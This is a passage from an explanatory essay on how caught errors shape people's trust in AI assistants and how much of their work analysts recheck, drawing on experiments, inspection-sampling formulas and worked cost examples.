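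Six correct drafts would bring the analyst's believed error rate below 9%, making checked drafts of the thirty-minute brief worth using again. But an analyst who writes everything by hand never sees those drafts, so their estimate doesn't fall (the hot stove effect). Asking for a draft anyway and checking it in full would take only about four minutes longer, on average, than writing the brief themselves.

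## Which errors do the most damage, and how far does suspicion spread?

An analyst may forgive an assistant for getting a complicated tax adjustment wrong, but not for miscopying a revenue figure from the first page of a filing. If people react this way, the damage from a caught error depends on the kind of error. It also depends on whether the analyst then doubts only the assistant's figures or the rest of its work too.

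### Failing at something easy

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this idea in 2006 with people using an automated aid to look for targets. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it made errors either on difficult trials alone or on easy trials as well, and the easy errors were misses for some people and false alarms for others. In both, people who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less, and they disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where they probably needed it most.

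*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a later paper on imperfect automation, cites this work for the point that people's dependence on an aid can vary with how obvious its errors are. People may hold an obvious error against the aid more than a subtle one, or they may simply notice more of the obvious ones.

Data from Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues' *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) help to separate these explanations. Participants read 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a jacket or a laptop, each with a label saying which product it described. A sentence that mentioned pockets and a hood was easy to label, while one that mentioned only buying something new and cheap was impossible. Three fictitious classifiers each got eight labels wrong, one only on easy sentences, another only on difficult ones and the third only on impossible ones. A fourth made no mistakes on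 the same sentences. Participants said whether they agreed with each label, got no feedback, and then estimated how many labels had been right.

| Where the mistakes were | True error rate | Labels people rejected | Error rate people estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 27% | 36% | 34% |
| Difficult sentences | 27% | 21% | 27% |
| Impossible sentences | 27% | 14% | 22% |
| No mistakes | 0% | 11% | 18% |

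The three faulty classifiers were equally accurate, but people thought the one that failed on easy sentences was the worst, and they noticed far more of its mistakes. Its users rejected 25 percentage points more of the labels than people whose classifier made no mistakes, and they estimated the error rate to be 16 points higher. When the mistakes were on difficult sentences, the increases were 10 and 9 points. A noticed mistake therefore did no more harm to the classifier's reputation on an easy sentence than on a difficult one. Many participants said they had agreed with the label when in doubt, so they would have missed many of the harder mistakes.

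*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) suggests that any visible failure matters more than how easy the task was. In three experiments, participants rated an AI that had to highlight everyone near a railway track in a series of images. Missing someone lowered the rating by about 30 points, even if that person was barely visible. If a human could easily have spotted the person, it fell about 12 points more. Participants rated the AI no higher for finding all fifteen people present than for finding the only one.

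### Judging an AI like a person

People have good reason to judge others harshly for mistakes on easy tasks, because these are much stronger evidence of low ability than mistakes on hard tasks. Suppose a strong junior analyst gets 1% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones wrong, while a weak one gets 10% and 70% wrong. The weak analyst is ten times as likely as the strong one to get an easy task wrong, but less than twice as likely to get a hard one wrong.

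Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people reason about AI in the same way, using their own sense of what is easy. They tested this with school mathematics questions and ChatGPT. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered a hard question correctly, saw how it had done on a different question, then revised their estimate. The researchers marked that answer right or wrong so nobody could overlook a failure.

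People lowered their estimates more after ChatGPT failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one. About 9% of people got the easy questions wrong, compared with 77% for the hard ones. Among the 425 people who saw ChatGPT fail, the published regression implies that the drop was about five percentage points larger for easy questions. This difference is not large, but noticing the error cannot explain it.

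In this case the stronger reaction was a mistake. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT that the researchers used answered 82% of their 414 questions correctly, and it did about as well on questions people found hard as on those they found easy. Failing an easy question was therefore no better evidence about its other answers than failing a hard one. The stronger reaction would be reasonable for an assistant that struggles with much the same questions as people do.

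Dreyfuss and Raux found a larger effect with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions and sometimes misunderstands them. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car to install the seat and one about the best brand of baby food are both useless, but only the first is a misunderstanding a person might make. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents real answers of one kind or the other, which other parents had rated equally useless.

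Beliefs about the chatbot's performance fell 80% further among participants who saw the stranger answers. When participants could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 39% of this group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Afterwards, 1.3% of this group (about six people) and 3.3% of the others (about fifteen) used it. These numbers are small, so they are weak evidence about continued use.

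### Bidding to use a tool that fails

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find the same penalty for easy errors but did not. Their 577 participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. For each diagram, they saw a sketch and a prompt someone had supposedly written for it, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

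Participants then bid to use the tool themselves on new diagrams. For each diagram, they stated the most they would pay, and the computer drew a random price. If the price was higher than their bid, they kept their money. Otherwise they paid the price, wrote a prompt and earned 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram. This procedure, called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, gives people a reason to bid honestly. The bid determines whether they buy but not how much they pay, so bidding more or less than a try is worth to them could leave them overpaying or missing a good deal. A person who sees a 60% chance of success and doesn't mind risk should bid 30 cents.

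The next table compares the average bids with the value of a try if the tool kept succeeding as often as it did in the demonstration.

| Errors in ten diagrams | Value of a try (cents) | Average bid (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 27 |
| 3 | 35 | 24 |
| 5 | 25 | 21 |

Bids fell as errors increased, but by much less than the value of a try did. Every bid was also below that value. Participants had to write their own prompts and could lose money, so they may have doubted their prompts or disliked the risk.

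Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about one cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.161). On average, one additional error of either kind lowered bids by about 1.5 cents. The penalty for easy errors also did not grow when people saw several of them, although the researchers had predicted it would.

This result does not rule out a small penalty. The standard error was about one cent, so the data would also fit a penalty of around three cents. Success paid 50 cents here, so the five percentage points that Dreyfuss and Raux found would be worth 2.5 cents. The results of the two experiments may therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest.

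The design may also have weakened the penalty. Participants saw every error plainly, so easy errors were no more noticeable than hard ones. They also saw a summary with the percentage of errors before bidding, so a striking failure was less likely to distort their estimates. Participants in the experiment with jackets and laptops were not shown each error plainly or given a summary.

The pattern was also easy to learn. The demonstration presented the diagrams roughly in order of complexity, either rising or falling, so the failures came close together. Someone who saw the tool fail on the three simplest diagrams and succeed on the rest could tell where it was weak. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with strange weaknesses if they can predict them, just as they rely on a calculator that can multiply but not talk. They propose testing this with errors that are harder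 to predict.

Easy errors lowered people's general expectations of how useful AI would be slightly more than hard errors did (p = 0.036). Among participants who rarely or never followed news and other material about AI, those who saw five easy errors also bid less than those who saw five hard ones. The bidding difference comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a further test.

Together, these experiments suggest that people lose slightly more trust after a failure at something easy, and perhaps more still after one that seems bizarre. An analyst who finds a miscopied revenue figure may therefore react somewhat more strongly than one who finds a faulty tax adjustment. But in ordinary use, much of the apparent difference could arise because the analyst never notices the faulty adjustment.

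### Suspicion that stays in one place

The missed-alarm study by Bahner and colleagues shows how narrow suspicion can be. It used the spacecraft simulation described earlier and involved 24 engineering students, one of whom the researchers excluded for not following instructions. The aid both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, it missed two of ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the others, who were only told that it could fail. All of them then used it for 100 minutes.

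Students who had experienced the missed alarms watched the system more closely while no alarm was showing, looking up about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. When the aid missed a fault in the test, 18% of them failed to notice it in time, compared with 80% of the students who had only heard a warning.

The aid missed another fault soon afterwards, and this time 18% and 22% failed to notice. A single missed alarm therefore seems to have made most of the second group watch for the next one. The groups were very small, but this is some of the most direct evidence that a single failure can improve monitoring.

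The students' suspicion did not spread to the diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and when the aid finally gave a wrong one, 74% of all the students followed it. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the necessary readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

Bahner and colleagues had seen the reverse in their earlier experiment, where wrong diagnoses during training did not make people watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing. The researchers consider this separation desirable because users who distinguish between functions can adjust their trust in each one. Missed alarms gave students little reason to suspect diagnoses that had always been right. But students who checked only what had already failed were no better prepared for a different failure. The researchers also cite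 an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) in which distrust spread from one function to another, so people do not always keep their trust in each function separate.

### Suspicion that spreads to other systems

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found much broader suspicion in 13 studies with 3,724 people. People were more inclined to generalize from one AI system's failure to another system than from one human's failure to another human.

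In one of the studies, 205 participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who received 56 hours of home care a week from the state of Arkansas. A recalculation in 2016 reduced this to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the new calculation, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that an algorithm or a person working for another state, Kentucky, would calculate benefits wrongly. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

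Participants might have expected algorithms to make more errors even before they read the story, so in another study Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35–40% of unemployment benefit calculations were inaccurate. The difference remained (5.44 for the algorithm and 4.77 for the person). Participants also thought that algorithms doing this kind of work were more alike than people doing it, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the difference. In a third study, the difference disappeared when the researchers told participants that members of the group had little in common.

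Knowing more about AI did not reduce the difference. It was about as large among people who worked or had trained in technology, and scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms did not predict it.

These participants read about someone else's experience and rated a system they would never use, so the studies do not show that an analyst who catches an error in one assistant will spend longer checking another's work. Distrusting one system because another made an error is also more reasonable for two writing assistants, which may run on the same model and make the same mistakes, than for two states' benefit systems, which may have come from different developers.

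Suspicion can also spread from one of an assistant's tasks to another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. The drop in bets that Dhuliawala and colleagues recorded also spread partly to another type of question. Dreyfuss and Raux cite research by Vafa and colleagues that found a limit to this spread, in which people used a language model's ability in mathematics to judge its ability in physics, but not in literature.

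Good impressions spread in the same way. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants made 60 choices between an AI and human test-takers on two color-coded sets of mathematics questions, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI got 66% of each set right, while humans got 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set right, so the best policy was to use humans for the easy set and the AI for the hard one. But 34% of participants chose the AI for both when it had a name and humanlike features, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

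The students in the spacecraft simulation had spent hours learning separate procedures for detecting and diagnosing faults, whereas readers of a news story knew only that an algorithm had failed. Suspicion may spread less when people can see how a system's parts differ, though no single experiment has compared the two situations. Users of a chatbot that writes everything in the same confident style have little to help them tell its parts apart.

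### What the wrong amount of suspicion costs

An analyst who finds a wrong net income in a ninety-minute brief has to decide how much of the next fifty briefs to recheck. They could recheck only the figures, all the facts (such as names, dates and descriptions of the business), or everything, including the assistant's conclusions.

Suppose that the full eighteen-minute check divides equally among the figures, the other facts and the conclusions, and that each six-minute part catches nine in ten of the errors there. If whatever caused the wrong figure also affects another part of the brief, that part is wrong in 5% of drafts. If not, it is wrong in 0.2%. As before, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error wastes 600. With q as the error rate of one part, its average cost in minutes per brief is:

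left unchecked = 600q

checked = 6 + 69q

Checking an affected part reduces the time lost per brief from 30 minutes to 9.5, saving about 20.6 minutes. Checking an unaffected part increases it from 1.2 minutes to 6.1, wasting about 4.9 minutes. The table shows how many more minutes the analyst would lose over fifty briefs than with the best choice.

| What the cause affects | Recheck figures only | Recheck all facts | Recheck everything |
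|---|---|---|---|
| Figures only | 0 | 247 | 494 |
| All facts | 1,028 | 0 | 247 |
| Everything | 2,055 | 1,028 | 0 |

With these numbers, suspecting too few facts wastes about four times as much time as suspecting too many by the same margin. An analyst who rechecks only the figures when all the facts are affected saves six minutes a brief, but sends out an average of 2.25 wrong facts that a check would have caught. An analyst who considers the three rows equally likely would do best to recheck everything, which would waste 247 minutes on average, compared with 1,028 for rechecking only the figures.

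A part of the brief is worth checking if there is at least a 19% chance that the cause affects it. This threshold depends heavily on how much time an escaped error wastes. If the error wasted 200 minutes instead of 600, the threshold would rise to 69%. Broad suspicion is therefore easier to justify for a brief that goes to a client than for notes that a colleague will read and correct.

The analyst may be able to tell which row applies by finding the cause of the error. If the assistant opened the filing for the wrong quarter, every fact it took from that filing is suspect. If it opened the right filing but read the wrong column, the names and descriptions are probably fine. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the other facts are affected and doesn't doubt the conclusions. Rechecking those facts in all fifty briefs would waste an average of 173 minutes, and leaving them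 unchecked would waste an average of 308. Knowing the cause for certain would therefore be worth almost three hours of the analyst's time.

When suspicion spreads to a second assistant, people can waste more time. If none of that assistant's work is affected, checking all of it wastes about 15 minutes per brief, or more than twelve hours over fifty briefs. But if the second assistant runs on the same model and makes the same mistakes, leaving its work unchecked could waste far more.

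## Does the error rate or the visibility of errors matter more?

An analyst choosing between two assistants might prefer the one that makes fewer errors or the one whose errors are easier to notice. The better choice depends partly on whether the analyst cares more about spending less time checking or sending fewer mistakes to clients, because error rate and visibility affect the two differently.

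Let p be the error rate and d the error visibility, here the chance that the analyst notices an error in a draft they check. If they check every draft, then on average

caught errors per draft = p × d

escaped errors per draft = p × (1 − d)

Suppose one assistant gets 5% of drafts wrong and the analyst notices one in five of its errors. A second gets 1% wrong, and the analyst notices every error. In a hundred drafts, the analyst would catch an average of one error from either assistant, so their experience would give them no reason to prefer one to the other. But an average of four wrong drafts from the first assistant would also reach clients, and none from the second.

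A lower error rate reduces both the errors users catch and the errors they miss. When errors are easier to see, users catch more of them, so the finished work gets better but the assistant seems to get worse. In Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment, people thought the classifier with the most noticeable mistakes was the least accurate.

### An inspection rule from the factory

People usually don't check everything, and how much they check depends on what they have caught so far. Harold Dodge's continuous sampling plan of 1943, a rule for inspecting goods on a production line, makes this dependence exact. Shankar and Mohapatra (1994), in *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan*, set out its steps:

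1. Inspect every item until i items in a row have no defects.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items, chosen without bias.
3. After finding a defect, go back to inspecting every item until i in a row are sound again.
4. Repair or replace every defective item found.

In the long run,

average share inspected = f ÷ [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i]

This formula assumes that inspectors notice every defect in the items they inspect. If they notice only some, the plan responds only to those, and p × d takes the place of p. As long as inspectors fix the defects they find, the share of items that leave the factory defective is

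share escaping = p × (1 − d × average share inspected)

The table applies the plan to an assistant's outputs, with i = 50 and f = 0.1.

| Error rate | Errors visible on inspection | Outputs inspected | Outputs that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 15.5% | 0.84% |
| 1% | One in five | 10.9% | 0.98% |
| 5% | All | 59.1% | 2.05% |
| 5% | One in five | 15.5% | 4.84% |
| 10% | All | 95.6% | 0.44% |
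| 10% | One in five | 23.4% | 9.53% |

An assistant that is wrong 1% of the time, with every error visible, gets exactly as much inspection as one that is wrong 5% of the time, with one error in five visible. But the second lets through nearly six times as many errors.

When every error is visible, the plan limits the damage a bad assistant can do. Fewer outputs go out wrong at a 10% error rate than at 5%, because inspectors rarely see fifty sound outputs in a row and so keep inspecting nearly everything. With these settings, at most about 2.2% of outputs would go out wrong at any steady error rate. Factories choose i and f to keep this maximum acceptable. When only one error in five is visible, this protection disappears, and the share of outputs that go out wrong rises with the assistant's error rate.

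The table also gives a reason to think the error rate matters more for someone who follows a fixed rule like Dodge's. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and one error in five is visible, cutting the error rate to 1% reduces escaped errors to 0.98% and slightly reduces inspection. Making every error visible instead reduces escaped errors only to 2.05% and almost quadruples inspection.

### What one defect sets off

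An analyst who followed this plan and found a wrong figure in their first brief would have to check all fifty remaining briefs. In a longer series, with a 1% error rate and every error visible, each caught error leads to a run of about 65 full checks, which finds an average of 0.65 further errors. If 5% of outputs are wrong and one error in five is visible, the run is just as long and finds as many errors. But the 65 outputs contain an average of 3.3 errors, so the analyst misses about 2.6 of them despite fully checking every output.

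According to Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, the plan's weakest point is the return to full inspection after a single defect, because it makes the workload change so often. Dodge and Torrey published a variant in 1951 that returns to full inspection only if a second defect turns up within the next k inspected items, where k usually equals i. If every error is visible and 1% of outputs are wrong, this variant cuts the share inspected from 15.5% to 11.6%, while the share that goes out wrong rises only from 0.84% to 0.88%. At a 5% error rate, the share inspected falls from 59% to 43%, but the share that goes out wrong rises from 2.05% to 2.86%.

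Waiting for a second error therefore does little harm if errors are rare, but is riskier if the assistant has suddenly got worse. Another variant by Dodge and Torrey addresses that risk by having inspectors check the next four items after a defect. An analyst could check the next four briefs in the same way before deciding whether to check the rest.

All these percentages are long-run averages, and the formulas treat the error rate as constant and errors as independent. In simulations by Mayureesawan, Dodge's formulas were very good approximations for production runs of at least 2,000 items. With only fifty briefs, an analyst's actual results could differ a lot from the table. People also don't follow fixed rules like these unless somebody tells them to.

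### The case for the error rate

Nobody has to notice an error that an assistant doesn't make. The best evidence that a lower error rate helps people in practice comes from research on warning systems and other automated aids.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies between people who worked with an imperfect aid and people who worked without one. They scored each comparison from −2 to 2, depending on whether the aid had made performance significantly worse or better, and fitted a line relating the scores to the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63–77%. Below that level, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

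In *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis, this time measuring the size of each difference in 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Wickens and Dixon had recorded only whether each difference was significant, which depends heavily on the number of participants. More reliable aids again helped more, and the estimated benefit reached zero at 65% reliability. But the confidence interval for that point now ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability accounted for only about 24% of the variation in how much an aid helped.

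Only two studies, both by the same research group, found harm. Without them, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a threshold. The evidence that more reliable aids are more useful is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular level of reliability below which people should work alone.

One of those two studies also found that aids with the same error rate can affect performance very differently. Two aids were each right 60% of the time, but one erred by raising false alarms and the other by missing real problems. The false alarms lowered performance by more than two standard deviations in both comparisons, a very large effect. The misses lowered it by one standard deviation in one comparison and did no harm in the other. In the group's other study, where the aids were 64% reliable, the two kinds of error lowered performance by about the same amount.

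Measured reliability also depends on which successes the tester counts. Rein and colleagues wanted a standard for Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may get too close. The program's reliability was above their confidence interval when they counted a large number of aircraft pairs that it had correctly ignored, and below the interval when they counted none. Similarly, someone who counts every correctly copied company name as a success will find a lower error rate for an assistant than someone who counts only the figures.

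Anthis and colleagues found that people respond to the number of errors they see. Participants bid less to use a tool that had failed more often. But a lower error rate does not always lead to correspondingly good results when a person is involved. Bansal and colleagues cite Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) among the studies that found this.

People can make poor use of a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had an aid that was quite good at telling signals from noise and displayed its level of certainty. They still did poorly, largely because they ignored it too often. Pairs of people working together combined their judgments much more efficiently.

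A lower error rate may also reduce visibility. Lijo mentions the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. If an assistant's error rate fell from 5% to 2.5%, but the analyst, who now rarely finds anything, noticed 60% of errors instead of 80%, errors would still escape in 1% of drafts. As this made-up example shows, the benefit of a better assistant can disappear if people become less attentive.

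### Errors that people can predict

An error can be visible without looking wrong if the user knows when the assistant tends to fail. That user can check the assistant's work in those cases and accept the rest. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn such patterns of failure in *Beyond Accuracy*, using a game in which objects of different shapes, colors and sizes moved along an assembly line.

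Participants had to decide whether each object was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, because the researchers had set the right answers at random. Participants could accept Marvin's advice, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 if it was wrong, or press a button to get the right answer and earn nothing. They learned the result each time. To make money, they had to work out when Marvin was wrong, for example, whenever the object was small and round.

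Participants' choices improved with practice. They earned more when one combination of two features, such as red and square, explained all Marvin's errors than when two such combinations did. They generally earned less when the objects had more features.

One participant learned too little from a caught error. Marvin was wrong about all small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the participant began rejecting Marvin's advice about small red circles but kept accepting it about small blue ones. The participant began rejecting the advice about small circles of any color only after several more losses.

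With these payments, if Marvin is right 80% of the time, someone who always accepts its advice makes 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object. Someone who knows exactly when Marvin is wrong makes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents. An AI with unpredictable errors would have to be right 96% of the time to be worth as much to someone who always accepted its advice. So an AI that is wrong five times as often can be just as useful if people know when to ignore it.

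Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, then replaced Marvin halfway through a game of 150 objects. The new version was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. When it made only errors the old version would also have made, people earned more than they would have without the update. When it made errors where the old version would have been right, they earned less than people who kept the old version, because they had to learn again when to expect errors.

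Ordinary retraining can move errors in this way. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was better overall but misclassified 24% to 60% of the cases the first had got right. A user who has learned where an assistant fails may therefore be worse off for a while after an update, even if the error rate falls.

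These games were much simpler than office work. Two or three visible features defined Marvin's errors, participants got feedback on every decision, and pressing a button always gave them the right answer. In the first study, the researchers also excluded the lowest-earning quarter of each group. People who use a chatbot at work rarely find such a neat pattern, and nobody tells them about the errors they miss. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), researchers have seldom compared patterns of AI errors.

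Designing an AI around predictability has also proved difficult. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, trained classifiers to suit a simulated user who accepts confident predictions and handles the other cases by hand. On data about loans, reoffending and hospital deaths, this training made the classifiers less accurate. In most cases it improved the result that the researchers calculated from the classifier's confidence, but when they scored the decisions as right or wrong, the simulated user did worse on all of these datasets.

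### Why the average can mislead

The assistant's average error rate may also differ from the rate a user encounters. Gans (2026) explains this in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* by comparing an AI to a bridge. The pylons are questions it can answer correctly, and it guesses at everything in between. Errors tend to be larger where the pylons are farther apart.

Suppose half the spans are 2 meters long and half are 8. The average span is 5 meters. But someone who crosses the bridge spends 80% of the walk on long spans, so the average length of the span they are standing on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 meters. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A test that gives every span equal weight makes the bridge look safer than it is for the people who use it. A benchmark with the same number of questions on every topic could mislead in the same way if users mostly ask about the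 topics the AI knows least about.

Someone who can tolerate an average of 6 meters should therefore stay off this bridge, even though its average span is only 5. If a perfect answer is worth 1 unit more than doing without the AI, Gans's formulas imply that this user would lose about 0.13 units per question by always relying on it. If the same user can see the pylons, they face the same AI errors but can use the AI only for the short spans. They then gain an average of about 0.13 units per question, counting the questions they don't use the AI for as zero.

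Knowing where the errors are is less useful once the AI is good enough. If the developer doubles the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 meters, and the user can rely on both without knowing which is which. Gans's paper is theoretical and does not measure any real AI. Gans also warns that users may take a long time to learn where an AI fails when their questions vary in many ways.

Real assistants can be this uneven. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of document work that financial firms do every day. One model was right on 92.7% of items overall, but on only 31.9% of those that required it to reconcile an account balance with a list of transactions. On these, it correctly judged whether the figures matched only about half the time, and it usually got the size of the discrepancy wrong.

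### Knowing which answers to check

Ahuja argues that the value of an AI tool in a regulated firm depends less on how often it is right than on how much of its work a person still has to check. The study used each model in three ways. In the first, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite its sources and state its confidence in each item. In the third, it did all of this, then reread its answers against the source and corrected them.

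Ahuja calculated how much of the output a reviewer would need to check, starting with the items with the lowest model confidence, to leave errors in no more than 1% of items. Ahuja used part of the data to choose the confidence level below which items would be checked, and the rest to test that level.

| Version | Items right | Items to check | Tests that met the 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
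| Sources and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Sources, confidence and rereading | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

Asking the models for sources and confidence halved the checking, even though they were right slightly less often. This is the study's strongest evidence for Ahuja's argument, because a lower error rate cannot explain the drop in checking.

But the 100% figure for the plain version follows from the method. Ahuja used the model's stated confidence to choose which checks to skip, so a reviewer had to check everything when there was none. On the simplest task, copying set fields from a fund document, every model was right every time. Someone who knew that could have skipped most of those checks without a confidence rating.

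Accuracy was also the most common obstacle to using the tools. Of the 72 combinations of task, model and version, 57 got everything right in at least one trial, the sort of result a firm might see in a demonstration. Only 32 met Ahuja's stricter standard for regular use, which required 99% accuracy, consistent answers, real citations and informative confidence ratings where these applied. Of the 25 that had a perfect trial but missed this standard, 22 were not accurate enough and 15 gave confidence ratings that did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough, though none failed on confidence ratings alone.

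Ahuja calls this last property detectability. It concerns the signals a model gives about its answers, whereas error visibility is whether a person notices that an answer is wrong. The signals were weak. On a scale where 0.5 is worthless and 1 is perfect, they averaged between 0.63 and 0.65 for the versions that stated confidence, and 0.52 for summaries of real filings. The checking shares are also calculations, not records of what human reviewers did.

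The study's own answer key contained an error that was hard to see. The key put a client in the wrong legal category, so two models lost marks for right answers and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake. The automatic checks all passed, and Ahuja found the error only after noticing an implausible result.

### When the checker has the wrong error rate in mind

Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers separates the true error rate from the believed one. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from Anthropic, reviewed drafts of the three-company brief and could look up the nine figures in them, one at a time. Lijo had put one wrong figure in some of the drafts. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

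In the main comparison, 12 of the 40 drafts, or 30%, contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it looked up figures in every draft and no error got through. When Lijo told it that only 3% of drafts were wrong, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40, and nine of the twelve errors got through, so 22.5% of briefs would have reached clients with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking but lost 135 minutes later per draft.

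The errors were equally common and equally easy to find in both conditions. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The whole difference between the conditions came from the error rate the reviewer believed, which determined whether it looked.

Warning the reviewer hardly helped. In another 40 reviews, Lijo again gave the rate as 3% but told the reviewer to treat claims about the assistant's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the figure unverified but checked nothing. Errors got through in 17.5% of briefs.

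These results come from an AI reviewer, not from people. The model had the costs in its instructions and mostly followed the arithmetic. It nearly always checked either everything or nothing, whereas a person might skim. The errors also came from a single study of one kind of brief.

The results show how low visibility could do harm even when a careful check would find every error. Most users don't know an assistant's error rate, so they have to judge it partly from the errors they notice. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong, but the analyst has been skimming them and has noticed only one error in five. The analyst may conclude that 1% of drafts are wrong. If errors take an average of five minutes to find and the other figures are the same as before, Lijo's formula for the best length of a check would give 0.8 minutes instead of 8.9. The mistaken belief would waste about 12 minutes per brief on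 average, including time lost later to missed errors.

### Fewer errors or faster checks?

Suppose a developer could either halve the assistant's error rate or halve the time it takes to find an error, for example by linking each figure to the right line of the filing. The second change makes errors more visible in a check of any given length. Lijo's model can compare the two changes for an analyst who knows the error rate and checks for the best length of time. The table gives the average minutes per brief spent on checking, repairing errors and dealing with missed ones, assuming that an error takes five minutes to find at first, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if missed.

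| Drafts wrong | No change | Half as many errors | Errors found in half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.3 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| 2% | 9.5 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.8% | 4.8 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

With these figures, making checks faster helps more than reducing errors if more than about 2.6% of drafts are wrong. Below that, reducing errors helps more. This is because an analyst has to check an unreliable assistant's work anyway, so a faster search saves time on every brief. With a very reliable assistant, the analyst does little or no checking, so there is little time to save.

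As long as the analyst still checks, halving the error rate leaves the share of briefs that go out wrong at 0.85%, while halving the time it takes to find an error reduces it to 0.42%. For an analyst like this one, the error rate therefore determines how long to check, but the number of errors that get through depends on how visible errors are and how much harm an escaped error does.

An analyst who doesn't know the error rate is worse off, because the visibility of errors then also affects how long they check. If they notice few errors, they will check too little and let more through than these figures suggest. Links to the filings would speed up each check and give the analyst a more accurate idea of how often the assistant is wrong.

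Which improvement to ask for depends on the work. For copying figures from filings, which Claude Haiku 5.5 did without an error in Lijo's briefs, further reducing errors would probably help more than making checks faster. In financial modeling, where even the best model did poorly in Vals AI's test, the analyst would gain more from finding the errors quickly.

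## How much of the time saved does checking use up in real work?

Field studies of AI at work usually measure all the checking people do and seldom separate out what one caught error adds. But the total does show how much that addition could matter. If checking already takes up most of the time an assistant saves, a user who checks slightly longer after an error could lose the rest. The same increase hardly matters if checking takes up only a small part of the time saved.

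### Slower with AI in 2025

The best-known trial found that AI saved no time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, followed 16 experienced programmers through 246 tasks between February and June 2025. They worked on open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

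The researchers also labeled screen recordings by what the programmers were doing. In 44 tasks with AI, the programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. For a task that took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that would be about 11 minutes. Without that work, AI would still have made the programmers about 8% slower. But the 9% probably leaves out some checking, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately.

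Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and three-quarters of them said they read every line it wrote. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the changes and started again by hand. Any extra checking on later tasks would add to that hour.

The 19% figure is out of date because it comes from early-2025 tools, and it was measured on large, mature projects that the programmers knew very well. Their mistaken impression of the tools is still relevant, because people who misjudge AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points are unlikely to know how much longer they check after catching an error.

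### One trial, several answers

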